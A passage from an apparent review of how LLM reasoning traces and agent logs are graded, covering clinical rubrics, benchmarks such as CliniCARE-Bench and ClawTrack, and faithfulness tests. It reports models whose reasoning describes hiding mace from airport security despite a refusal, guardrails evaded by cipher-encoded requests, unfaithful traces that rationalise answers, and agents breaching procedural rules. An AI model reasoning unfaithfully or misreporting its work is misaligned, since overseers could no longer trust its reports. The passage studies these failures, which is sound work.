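Without the rationales, the judge gave every model a high score and barely distinguished good reasoning from bad. The judges in *RubricBench* likewise did much better with human criteria than with their own. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might depend less on the rationales. But the rationales alone are not enough. When Zhou and colleagues had other judges score Llama-3.3-70B's explanations using the same rationales, the larger judges gave it .52 to .55, while three small ones gave it .70 to .89.

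Experts needed about 62 hours to grade one set of explanations. GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents.

The experts scored MedGemma-27B, a small medical model, above OpenAI's much larger o3. They graded the explanation that each model wrote with its answer, so a model that explains itself briefly loses points for steps it took but left out. MedGemma-27B's higher score may therefore not mean that it reasons better. Zhou and colleagues also found wrong answers with partly correct reasoning, and at least one correct answer with flawed reasoning, as in the invented trace.

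### Early and final diagnosis

Evaluators can also examine the reasoning behind a final answer by asking for intermediate answers. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 models 29 cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages. The model first had to give a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, and later choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Medical students compared 16,254 answers with the manual's key.

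Models did worst on the differential diagnosis and best on the final one. Many had a failure rate above 80% on the differential, where any answer that wasn't completely correct counted as a failure. The results look less severe when measured by average accuracy, which was about 21 percentage points higher for final diagnosis than for differential diagnosis in a statistical model of all the answers. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, when a doctor would keep several possibilities open.

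That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The students graded answers at each stage, not reasoning traces, so the study can't show how a model arrived at its list. The failure rate also counts an answer as wrong if it omits one correct option or includes one incorrect option, so longer lists are more likely to fail. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time gets a list of three options entirely right in 73% of cases, but a list of ten in only 35%. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are no longer current. The study does show that a good score for final diagnoses can hide much weaker work earlier in the same case.

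Rao and colleagues propose a combined score that is meant to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas on the axes of a pentagon and divide the resulting shape's area by that of a full pentagon. This equals multiplying each pair of neighboring scores and averaging the five products. A model with .90 in every area gets .81. A model with 1.0 in four areas and .50 in the fifth has the same average accuracy and gets .80, so the reward for balance is tiny. The combined score spreads the models out more, from .64 to .78 compared with .81 to .90 for accuracy, but squaring the accuracies would do nearly the same. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of .98.

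### A seven-domain clinical rubric

MedR-Bench, MedThink-Bench and the staged cases each cover part of clinical reasoning. Jiang and colleagues try to combine these parts in one rubric, proposed in September 2026 and in its second version by late October. It has seven domains, most of them subdivided, and graders score each part from 1 to 5, guided by short descriptions of the scores called anchors. The table paraphrases the lowest and highest anchors for one part of each domain.

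| Domain (part) | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | A false statement could directly harm the patient | All important statements are correct, and findings are kept apart from inferences |
| Reasoning process (completeness) | Several critical steps are missing | Every required step, or a defensible equivalent, is present |
| Diagnostic reasoning (differential) | Misses a dangerous condition that the evidence pointed to | Ranks the possibilities and names the findings that separate them |
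| Temporal reasoning (order of events) | Events are out of order | The order is correct, with explicit times |
| Uncertainty (expressed confidence) | Certain about an ambiguous case | Separates established, probable and possible conclusions |
| Safety (escalation) | Misses an emergency described in the case | Sends the patient to the right care, promptly and clearly |
| Communication (audience) | Technical jargon for a layperson, for example | Language suits the reader throughout |

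The rubric is generic, so someone has to write a key for each case, listing the required findings, acceptable alternatives and dangerous errors. Graders judge a differential by the evidence the model had at the time, not by the diagnosis doctors later confirmed. When one mistake lowers several scores, they record it once and link the scores to it, so that nobody counts it as several errors.

Dangerous errors also raise a separate flag. Whoever writes the case must list these errors before seeing any answers, and the grader must record the words that triggered the flag. The flag appears beside the scores, and good work elsewhere can't remove it. Unlike a gate, it does not set the score to zero.

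A grader might assess the invented trace as follows on factual accuracy and the four parts of the reasoning domain. The proposal calls the second part "validity".

| Part | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4 | Every statement is true, but step 6 presents an inference as an established fact |
| Soundness of each step | 2 | The main conclusion does not follow from the D-dimer result |
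| Coherence | 3 | The possibility of a heart attack is left open |
| Efficiency | 4 | Only step 5 adds nothing |
| Completeness | 1 | There is no check for a heart attack and no scan to confirm the clot |

The four reasoning scores average 2.5, although the diagnosis is correct.

The score for soundness is debatable. The anchor for a 3 allows one or two questionable inferences if they don't materially change the main conclusion, and step 6 didn't change it, because the diagnosis happens to be right. The anchor for a 2 also fits, because it covers important conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. Jiang and colleagues write that a correct answer with seriously flawed reasoning should score poorly, which favors the 2, but someone working only from the anchors could reasonably choose the 3. Whether the trace gets a safety flag depends on whether the case's author listed the missing heart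 check as a dangerous omission.

Disagreements of this kind matter because nobody has yet measured whether graders agree when they use the rubric, whether its scores reflect clinical reasoning or whether they are useful in practice. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) acknowledge this in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and call the anchors provisional. Experience with human trainees suggests that good agreement is possible but takes work. Jiang and colleagues review an older tool for grading the reasoning in medical students' admission notes, which had intraclass correlations of only .53 to .64. A revised version, which its developers tested on the notes of qualified doctors in training, reached .84.

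### Rubrics built from observed mistakes

Jiang and colleagues derived their criteria from the literature on good reasoning. The opposite approach is to collect bad reasoning and list what went wrong. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, do this automatically for coding, mathematics and chemical engineering, in four steps:

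1. **Compress.** A language model reduces each trace to the steps that influenced the final answer. This removes exploration that the model abandoned.
2. **Extract errors.** For each trace with a wrong answer, a language model compares the compressed trace with the correct solution and describes the mistakes that could have caused the failure.
3. **Organize.** Each mistake becomes a rubric item with a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognizing it. A model then merges related keywords.
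4. **Classify new traces.** A judge first picks the keywords that apply to a new trace, then checks only the items under those keywords. If any item applies, the judge rejects the trace.

An item drawn from the invented trace might have the keyword "D-dimer" and the description "Treats a high D-dimer as proof of a clot". The judge would look for a trace that goes from the test result to the diagnosis without a scan. The actual rubrics have 234 items for coding, 250 for mathematics and 296 for chemical engineering. With the keywords, the judge doesn't have to compare every trace with every item.

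Compressing the reasoning would need more care in medicine. Ruling out pneumonia was one of the physician's five required points, and a summary that kept only the steps leading to the diagnosis might omit it.

Weir and colleagues tested the method on new traces, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. A trace is "bad" here if its final answer is wrong. The table also includes a separate test on philosophy and psychology questions. The shares of good traces that passed are calculated from the averages Weir and colleagues report.

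| Field | Bad traces caught, without and with rubric | Good traces passed, without and with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12%, 63% | 100%, 72% |
| Mathematics | 16%, 61% | 91%, 56% |
| Chemical engineering | 78%, 83% | 58%, 60% |
| Philosophy and psychology | 23%, 34% | 92%, 79% |

Without a rubric, the judge accepted nearly every trace in coding and mathematics. With one, it rejected far more of the bad traces but also many good ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good traces accepted and the share of bad traces rejected, rose from .56 to .68 in coding and from .54 to .59 in mathematics. It did not improve in philosophy and psychology, perhaps because the two subjects involve different mistakes and a correct answer is harder to define.

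The trade-off is worse when bad traces are rare. Only about a quarter of the mathematics traces had wrong answers. Based on the published rates, the judge rejected about 60 of the 124 traces, and 41 of those had correct answers, so an auditor would spend most of the time on false alarms. A developer who can easily generate new traces might accept that, but a hospital reviewing every rejected case by hand might not.

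Some of those false alarms may point to real faults, however. The labels come from the final answers, so a trace that reaches the right answer through a bad step counts as good, and a judge that catches the bad step is marked as raising a false alarm. The invented trace would be an example.

The judge also had trouble applying the rubric items. When Weir and colleagues tested it on the traces that had supplied the errors, it rejected only 43 to 66% of those with wrong answers. In coding, compressing the traces was essential. Without compression, the judge rejected 95% of the bad traces but also 97% of the good ones, partly because some full traces were too long for the model and had to be cut. A second check of each rejection made the coding judge more lenient. It then passed 81% of good traces but caught only 39% of bad ones. The results also depend on the model. When Qwen3-235B both wrote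 and applied the rubric, balanced accuracy in coding fell from .63 to .54.

### Reasoning in named steps

Much of the difficulty of grading written reasoning comes from interpreting free text. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, avoid some of it by training a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format. Each step has a name from a short list, an input and an output. The format looks like computer code but is never run, and the inputs and outputs can be ordinary text, so it suits tasks that a strict notation could not handle.

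The main test is medical calculation from patient notes. One calculation, for a severe inflammatory reaction called SIRS, gives points for an abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. The model lists the rules, then for each one finds the patient's value, converts the units, applies the rule and updates the score. If the list has four rules and the trace has only three steps named "evaluate rule", the model skipped one. A simple program can detect this by counting the steps, without a judge.

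Leng and colleagues call such checks structured audits. They wrote the audits by hand and compared how accurate the model's answers were when its traces passed and when they failed.

| Check | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation step for each rule | 14% | 21% | 47% |
| Points added up correctly | 20% | 26% | 48% |
| Arithmetic correct (formula tasks) | 49% | 84% | 83% |

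The first two checks identify traces that deserve a closer look, but the third does not. Half the traces failed it, but most of these failures were probably harmless rounding, because the check requires exact arithmetic while the benchmark accepts answers within a small margin.

A typicality audit evaluates reasoning traces by the order of their step names, without using the steps' content or handwritten rules. A statistical model learns which sequences are common for a task and assigns each trace a probability. On the formula tasks, 97% of the most typical third of traces had correct answers, compared with 72% of the least typical third. On the rule tasks, the figures were about 57% and 32%. An auditor could use these probabilities to decide which traces to read first.

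But how typical a reasoning trace is doesn't always indicate whether it's correct. When Leng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet use the same format for the rule tasks, its most typical traces were correct less often than its least typical ones (32% versus 46%), though the difference could be due to chance. If a model usually makes the same mistake, its typical traces will contain that mistake.

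Structured audits can also miss errors in reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed each of the structural checks on at least 95% of its rule traces, yet only 31% of its answers were correct. It wrote the right steps in the right order but carried them out badly. Similarly, the invented trace could pass a check for a step named "interpret D-dimer" even if its interpretation of the result were wrong. Leng and colleagues compare their audits to software tests, which catch only the faults someone thought to test for. The method also requires a model that writes in the format, so it can't audit ordinary traces.

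### Judging the safety of reasoning separately

A reasoning trace can contain dangerous material even when the final response does not. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get mace past airport security. The model refuses in its final response, but its reasoning has already described ways to hide the mace. If users can see the reasoning, the refusal offers little protection. *TRACE* is about harmful requests in general, not professional work, but the same could happen when a client asks a legal model how to conceal evidence.

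The benchmark has separate safety labels for the request, the reasoning trace and the final response. It covers 1,993 requests in English and Chinese and 5,000 pairs of traces and responses. Three language models labeled each part by majority vote, and each model had to quote the passage that justified its label. A program checked that the quotation appeared word for word in the text. If no model in the majority had supplied a quotation that passed this check, human annotators chose the label.

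Overall, 46% of the traces and 45% of the responses were unsafe. These rates are weak evidence about models in ordinary use, because two of the four models that produced the text had been altered not to refuse.

Wu and colleagues then tested 18 guardrail models, which developers use to detect and block unsafe content. The guardrails' average F1 was 76% for requests, 71% for responses and 66% for reasoning traces. The best guardrail on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, reached 84%. It missed about 14% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe ones. When users had disguised their requests with ciphers or similar encoding, its F1 on traces fell to 39%.

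Only four of the guardrails explained their decisions. Wu and colleagues measured how many words each explanation shared with the quoted evidence to see whether the guardrail had found the right passage. The best score for traces was 15%, which they take as a sign that guardrails can't reliably locate unsafe content. The measure exaggerates the problem, because every extra word lowers the score. If the evidence is ten words long and a 100-word explanation quotes all ten, the score is 2 × 10/(10 + 100), or 18%. A fairer test would require guardrails to quote only the passage, as the three labeling models had to do.

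## Grading logged investigations against rules of procedure

Because a reasoning trace may not faithfully show how a model reached its answer, an auditor may prefer to grade the action log. If a model writes that it checked every laboratory value, an auditor can look in the log to see which values it requested. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, therefore grades only what an outsider can observe.

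In many jobs the steps also matter for their own sake. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible. The customer may well be eligible, but the agent had no way of knowing. The judge in this study is told that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure".

Some breaches of procedure matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect outcome scores. In eleven instances, an agent did arithmetic in its text instead of using the required calculator. It added $248 and $259 correctly in one of them, but an agent working this way could get another sum wrong. A much more common breach (449 of 723 in Claude's runs) was sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time. The rules forbade this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the result.

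A log can also lack information an auditor needs. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), ordinary logs record which tools an agent called and with what inputs, but not whether it then gave the user an accurate account. An auditor therefore has to read the log and the output together.

### Cases, tools and rules

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that tests of medical agents should assess the safety of the process as well as the final output. *CliniCARE-Bench*, the source of the kidney case, does this for reviews of hospital records. Each of its 25 scenarios is a question that reviewers often ask, such as whether doctors treated a stroke quickly enough or whether a patient's discharge prescriptions match the drugs taken at home. Each scenario covers 30 real patients from one academic hospital, making 750 cases.

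Clinicians wrote rules for each scenario that determine which of the four verdicts a record supports. In the kidney scenario, for example, a verdict of "no" requires at least two creatinine values from the 48 hours after the scan, because a single normal value could miss the peak. With only one normal value, the correct verdict is that the record lacks the necessary data. Agents see only some of these rules, which are included in the question.

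The agent investigates one patient at a time, with tools for retrieving laboratory results, notes, prescriptions and other records. It can also run calculations and search a library of clinical guidelines, and must work out which ones apply. The system logs every request so that an auditor can replay it. At the end, the agent submits a report with its verdict, confidence and the evidence for its claims.

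The clinicians also wrote a process rubric for each scenario, with four to nine required steps and three to eight prohibited shortcuts, each weighted 1 or 2. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reads the report alongside the log. If the report describes a check that the log contradicts, the judge grades what the agent did.

### The process score and defect-free accuracy

The process score for a case is:

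max(0, (weight of required steps performed − weight of shortcuts taken) / total weight of required steps)

This resembles HealthBench's formula, except that the floor at zero applies to each case's score rather than the average. The table shows an invented rubric for the kidney case and two agents that both correctly answer yes.

| Item | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the baseline from the prescribed source | +2 | Done | |
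| Retrieves every creatinine value from the 48 hours | +2 | Done | |
| Checks for long-term dialysis | +2 | Done | Done |
| Confirms the time of the scan in the radiology report | +1 | | |
| Treats the time of the order as the time of the scan | −1 | Taken | |
| Infers the injury from a billing code alone | −2 | | Taken |

The required steps have a total weight of 7. Agent A scores (6 − 1)/7, or .71, and agent B scores (2 − 2)/7, or 0. If agent B had taken another shortcut, the floor would have kept its score at 0. The floor can matter in practice because in one of the 25 scenarios the penalties add up to more than the total weight of the required steps.

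Defect-free accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent reaches the correct verdict and takes no prohibited shortcut. It gives no partial credit, so agents A and B both score zero on this case, although A's mistake is much smaller.

The gate does not penalize missing steps. Suppose agent C also answers yes but performs none of the required steps and takes none of the listed shortcuts. It gets full credit for defect-free accuracy even though its process score is 0, so an auditor needs both measures.

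### Checking citations and coverage

Chatrath and colleagues also check whether the patient's record supports each report and whether the agent looked for everything it needed.

| Check | What it measures | Range across 16 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Record precision | Share of cited record numbers that appear in what the agent retrieved | .985 to 1.000 |
| Claim precision | Share of claims that the cited evidence supports | .869 to .971 |
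| Retrieval coverage | Share of required sources that the agent searched | .689 to .900 |
| Finding coverage | Share of required findings that the report addresses | .604 to .843 |

A program computes record precision and retrieval coverage from the log, and the judge decides the other two. A search that returns nothing still counts towards retrieval coverage, because the absence of a test result can be a finding.

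The systems almost never invented record numbers, so checking for invented numbers hardly distinguishes one system from another. When the cited evidence did not support a claim, it usually did not address the point, and it contradicted the claim only about a sixth to a quarter of the time.

The systems also tended to use only part of the relevant guidance. On average, 76 to 90% of the guidelines they cited applied to the case, but they cited only 41 to 70% of those that applied. A reviewer who checked only the guidelines cited in a report would miss the omissions. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 303 citations to documents or passages that don't exist in the library, and GPT-5.5 produced none.

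Chatrath and colleagues conclude that claim precision depends mainly on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, rather than the model. The evidence for this is limited because the harnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran only their own company's models, so differences between these harnesses could also come from how each company trains its models to write reports.

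### Results for 16 systems

The best system reached the correct verdict in 76.1% of cases and the worst in 65.3%. Defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower, meaning that between one in sixteen and one in five correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut, depending on the system. The table shows eight of the systems, with all figures in percent.

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Process score | Firm verdict when it should defer | Deferral when the record is clear |
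|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 38.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 32.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 70.8 | 30.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 67.5 | 80.0 | 31.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8 | 60.8 | 75.2 | 39.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 56.1 | 65.2 | 52.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 46.0 | 14.0 |

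Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from seventh place on accuracy to twelfth on defect-free accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol also overtakes Claude Sonnet 5, but the two are so close on both measures that the change may be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini each cost about 20 cents per case and are within half a point of each other on accuracy, but Luna's process score is ten points higher. A buyer who compared only accuracy and price would miss that difference. GPT-5.4-mini made more than twice as many recorded tool calls as Luna, so making more calls doesn't necessarily mean a better investigation.

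The overall ranking is a poor guide to any single clinical question. GPT-5.6 Luna came twelfth overall but scored highest for accuracy on the kidney scenario, at 93%, while Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60%. Thirty patients are too few for a precise estimate, but a hospital that wants an agent for one type of review should test it on that type.

### When the record cannot settle the question

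All sixteen systems were more likely to fail to defer when they should have than to defer when the record was clear. They gave a firm yes or no in 21 to 55% of the cases that called for deferral, and deferred in 7 to 17% of those that the record could settle. The same pattern appeared in a subset of 148 cases, a larger share of which called for deferral.

These rates reflect trouble recognizing which cases to defer, rather than a low number of deferrals. When the systems reported a lack of data, they were right only 46 to 67% of the time. The published percentages imply that 150 of the 750 cases called for deferral, and that Claude Opus 5 gave about 48 unjustified firm verdicts and about 63 unnecessary deferrals. Gemini 3.1 Pro deferred about 185 times, more often than it should have.

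A reviewer can't always rely on an agent's stated confidence to find these errors. Chatrath and colleagues grouped each system's reports by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was about 5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 but 25 to 26 for the three Gemini systems.

Repeating the investigation doesn't reliably reveal the errors either. Five systems each investigated the 148 cases three times, and in 14 to 21% of cases they returned the same wrong verdict every time. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy by only 0.7 points.

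#### A patient with liver disease

One patient with cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, came to the hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, confusion caused by toxins that build up when the liver fails. These episodes usually have a trigger. Chatrath and colleagues explain that the task in this scenario is to determine whether the record shows a trigger and whether doctors checked for the other likely ones.

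The record contained several possible triggers. The patient had stopped taking the drug that clears the toxins, and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. The patient also had fluid in the abdomen. Doctors should have sampled it to test for infection, the most dangerous possibility, but nobody did, so the correct verdict under the scenario's rules is a lack of data.

Thirteen of the sixteen systems gave a firm verdict, and twelve of those verdicts were yes. Seven took a prohibited shortcut by ruling out the infection without a fluid test. They relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which can rule it out.

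GPT-5.6 Sol took no shortcut and performed three of the five required steps. It was the only system to flag that doctors had never investigated an important possible trigger. It then answered "no" with 88% confidence. An auditor who saw only that answer would miss that the model had found this gap in the record.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus gave the correct verdict but received no credit for any of the required steps. Their stated confidence was 0%, 95% and 50%, respectively. Because they also took no listed shortcut, all three count as successes for defect-free accuracy, as does agent C.

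The twelve systems that answered yes may have done so partly because they understood the question differently. A doctor who was asked only whether the episode had a trigger could reasonably point to the missed medication. The answer becomes indeterminate because the scenario also requires someone to have checked for infection, and the agents did not have the full rules.

### How reliable the verdicts and grades are

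GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each investigated every case with the full rules, and the majority verdict became the reference verdict. All three models agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the remaining 11, where all three gave different verdicts.

Clinicians then checked a sample of 75 cases. They agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts in the sample but with only 18 of the 24 majority ones. If the same rate holds for all 183 split cases, about 46 reference verdicts are wrong, or 6% of the benchmark. The sample is small, but an error of that size could easily change the ranking of systems one or two points apart.

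The check was also not fully independent, because the clinicians worked from the three models' reports rather than the patient's record. They could catch a misapplied rule, but probably not a laboratory result that all three models had missed. This may help explain why each clinician agreed more closely with the reference verdicts (kappas of .87 and .81) than with the other clinician (.69).

GPT-5.5 supplied one of the three votes, graded the process and came first on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro also supplied a vote but came seventh, so voting did not guarantee a high score. A program scores accuracy by comparing each verdict with the reference, without a judge.

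To test the process grades, Chatrath and colleagues had five judges grade every log three times. The judges gave similar overall scores, with a multi-rater kappa of about .65, but 16% of the criteria were contested. The most contested criteria were the ones a separate expert review had found too vague, and clinicians will revise them.

When GPT-5.5 graded finding coverage a second time on 200 reports, it repeated 97.9% of its decisions (kappa = .95), but a consistent judge can still be biased. OpenAI's five systems had scores among the highest for claim precision, which GPT-5.5 grades alone. GPT-5.5's own reports ranked fourth among the five, which counts against simple self-preference but not against a preference for OpenAI's style. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that only an independent judge could test this directly. None of these checks compares GPT-5.5's process grades with a clinician's.

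Long logs may also receive too many penalties. When the report and log exceed about 500,000 characters, the judge grades them in sections and counts a shortcut if it finds one in any section. If the judge wrongly reported a given shortcut in 2% of sections, a log with five sections would have about a 10% chance of an undeserved penalty.

The list of shortcuts is fixed in advance, so an agent isn't penalized for using a new one. The number of prohibited shortcuts varies between scenarios, so a clean record is easier to achieve in some than in others. The same list applies to all thirty patients in a scenario, although a shortcut that is dangerous for one patient may be harmless for another.

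### Grading every turn

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) grades each turn of an agent's work. In each turn, the agent writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and receives the result. The judge sees the thoughts as well as the actions, so the grades depend partly on the agent's written reasoning.

The benchmark has 320 tasks in eight fields, including 40 in finance and 40 in law. The agents use simulated services such as email and calendars. The field names can be misleading. One of the "legal" tasks is to delete every to-do item whose title contains "Test". This task checks whether the agent asks for confirmation first, which is a useful habit but not a rule of legal practice.

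The judge scores each turn from 0 to 1 on four dimensions, using descriptions of good and bad behavior written for the task. In one finance task, the agent has to compare a company's sales records, bank payments and invoices.

| Dimension | Example of behavior that earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Goal alignment | Plans to match the three files by transaction number |
| Efficiency | Reads all three files in one step |
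| Information use | Uses the column names found in the files |
| Result verification | Checks that matches and exceptions add up to the total number of transactions |

The score for a turn is:

goal alignment × (.4 × efficiency + .4 × information use + .2 × result verification)

An agent that works efficiently toward the wrong goal gets a low score. A run's process score is the average of the scores for all its turns. The run passes only if its process score is at least .60 and its separate outcome score is at least .75.

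In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university paper and calculate the volume of a bag for carrying fish. It got the right answer in six turns but opened an irrelevant page in the third. That turn scored .30 for goal alignment, .10 for efficiency, .20 for information use and .50 for verification, for an overall score of .30 × (.04 + .08 + .10), or .066. That turn lowered the run's average from .78 to .66, but the run still passed.

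Whether the detour deserved such a low score depends on whether the agent could have known before opening the page that it was irrelevant. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), another benchmark for grading single steps, has a neutral label for reasonable steps that turn out to add little, so that agents don't lose points for necessary exploration.

An average over many turns, like an average over many questions, can hide a serious mistake. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by setting the outcome score to zero for severe safety violations, but the average can still hide other mistakes. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, by contrast, one prohibited shortcut is enough to lose credit for defect-free accuracy.

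Wu and colleagues tested 21 models, with three runs per task. On tasks without images or video, Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least one run on 76.4% of tasks, the highest share. Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent, passing all three runs on 51.1% of these tasks, compared with 46.7% for Opus 4.7. The process threshold filtered out 21.2% of passes as lucky, meaning they had a good outcome but a poor process. Process scores correlated only moderately with task success (.47).

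Models in general scored lowest on result verification. The scoring method may explain some of this weakness. In the fish-bag run, the judge gave .50 for verification on each of the first five turns, the score Wu and colleagues describe as the default before the final turn. With that default, an agent that checked its final answer perfectly would average only .58 over six turns.

As in CliniCARE-Bench, one model has several roles. Experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 used them as a guide to write the rest, which people then reviewed. Opus 4.8 also judges the runs and competes in the benchmark. It had the highest process score on tasks without images or video, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on tasks with them, even though Opus 4.8 was the judge.

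The judge's scores had a correlation of .91 with those of three human experts on 50 turns. When four judge models graded the same runs, the average correlation between two judges was .81. Such correlations can remain high even if a judge adds a few points to every run by its own model. Comparing the average score each judge gives Opus 4.8 would test for favoritism more directly.

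## What written reasoning proves, and what training on rubric scores does to it

A hospital reviewer who grades a model's reasoning usually wants to know whether to rely on the model, not only whether one piece of text holds up. The argument from a good trace to a trustworthy model needs three premises:

1. The trace is sound.
2. The trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.
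3. The model will reason the same way in other cases.

A rubric tests only whether the written reasoning is sound. Suppose another model is given the case of the woman who became breathless after her knee replacement, and it writes a trace that would satisfy any physician. The trace mentions the surgery and the swollen calf, treats the high D-dimer as compatible with a clot but not as proof, and recommends a CT scan. But the referral letter included the sentence "I suspect a pulmonary embolism." The model may have adopted that diagnosis and then written down the findings that fit it. The trace would earn the same marks whether the model reasoned from the findings or copied the letter, but a model that copies referral letters will misdiagnose patients whose doctors guessed wrong.

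### Changing the evidence and watching the answer

Nobody can determine a model's actual reasoning from its trace, but a tester can find out what influences the answer by changing one thing at a time. Here the tester could change the letter to "I suspect pneumonia", leave the rest of the record alone, and run each version many times, since answers vary between runs. If the model diagnoses a clot in 19 of 20 runs with the original letter and in 8 of 20 with the altered one, the letter had a large effect. Traces that never mention the letter then omit something that helped decide the answer.

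A tester can also edit the trace itself and let the model finish from there.

| Edit | Expected result if the answer depends on the trace |
|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The answer changes if the lost steps mattered |
| Insert a mistake | The answer follows the mistake |
| Delete a step | The answer changes if it needed that step |
| Reword the trace without changing its meaning | The answer stays the same |

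These tests can be hard to interpret. The surgery and the swollen calf both point to a clot, so deleting either one may not change the answer even if the model used both. When an edit does change the answer, it shows that the model uses its trace, but the letter may also have influenced the answer.

Asking the model what influenced it is not a good substitute. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would affect their answers. They conclude that a model's reports about itself are supplementary evidence at most, and that testing faithfulness requires a separate experiment that changes the clinical evidence or the reasoning.

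### Finding a single unfaithful trace

Many studies of faithfulness report only how often traces are unfaithful overall, but an auditor has to judge a single trace. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven methods for judging individual traces. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.) The test set had over 1,000 traces from four models answering questions in logic, mathematics, general knowledge and biology. Two specialists in language model reasoning labeled each trace as faithful or unfaithful.

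The specialists couldn't see inside the models either, so they relied on signs in the text. Some traces seemed to justify an answer the model had already reached, and others had gaps, contradictions or steps with no real connection to the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step. The specialists agreed closely on the final labels, with kappas from .81 to .97, but they had first discussed their disagreements and discarded the traces they could not agree on.

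| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the correct answers had an unfaithful trace, and 48% of the wrong answers had a faithful one. On biology questions, the share of unfaithful traces rose from 20% for familiar kinds of question to 74% for unfamiliar kinds, so a hospital that checks a model on routine cases may learn little about its traces on unusual cases.

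The best of the eleven methods was generally a judge that read the whole trace and decided whether it was faithful. The table compares its average F1 score over the four subjects with the averages for random guessing and for the method of inserting a mistake.

| Model that wrote the traces | Random guess | Inserted mistake | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .40 | .57 | .74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .40 | .47 | .71 |
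| GPT-4o-mini | .26 | .35 | .57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .23 | .40 | .47 |

The judge scored lower on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini than on Qwen, but so did random guessing, because F1 falls when there are fewer unfaithful traces to find. The judge beat guessing by about .31 for both Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, and by clearly less (.24) only for Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that the judge's scores were lower because stronger models write more convincing unfaithful traces, but the margins over guessing fit that explanation only for Gemini.

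The comparison between methods favors the judge too. The specialists made their labels by reading, and a judge that reads for the same signs should tend to agree with them. Inserting a mistake tests something different, so when the result conflicts with the label, either could be wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* therefore measures how well a method finds traces that look unfaithful to a specialist. A specialist would probably have labeled the trace about the breathless woman as faithful, however much the letter influenced the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes a detector that compares the trace with the computation inside the model, but its experiments also use the specialists' labels.

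#### What C2-Faith measures

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses "faithfulness" in another sense. It tests how well judges check soundness and completeness, meaning whether they notice that a step doesn't follow from the steps before it or that steps are missing. As Jiang and colleagues point out, this test can't establish that a trace caused the answer.

Researchers who insert errors into solutions themselves know where the faults are. Mittal and Arike took 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct. In each one, they replaced a step near the middle with a plausible one that doesn't follow from what came before. The new step could still be true on its own, such as "4! = 24" in place of "5! = 120". Three judges then read the altered solutions and the intact ones.

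| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Intact solutions flagged | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 40% | 68% |

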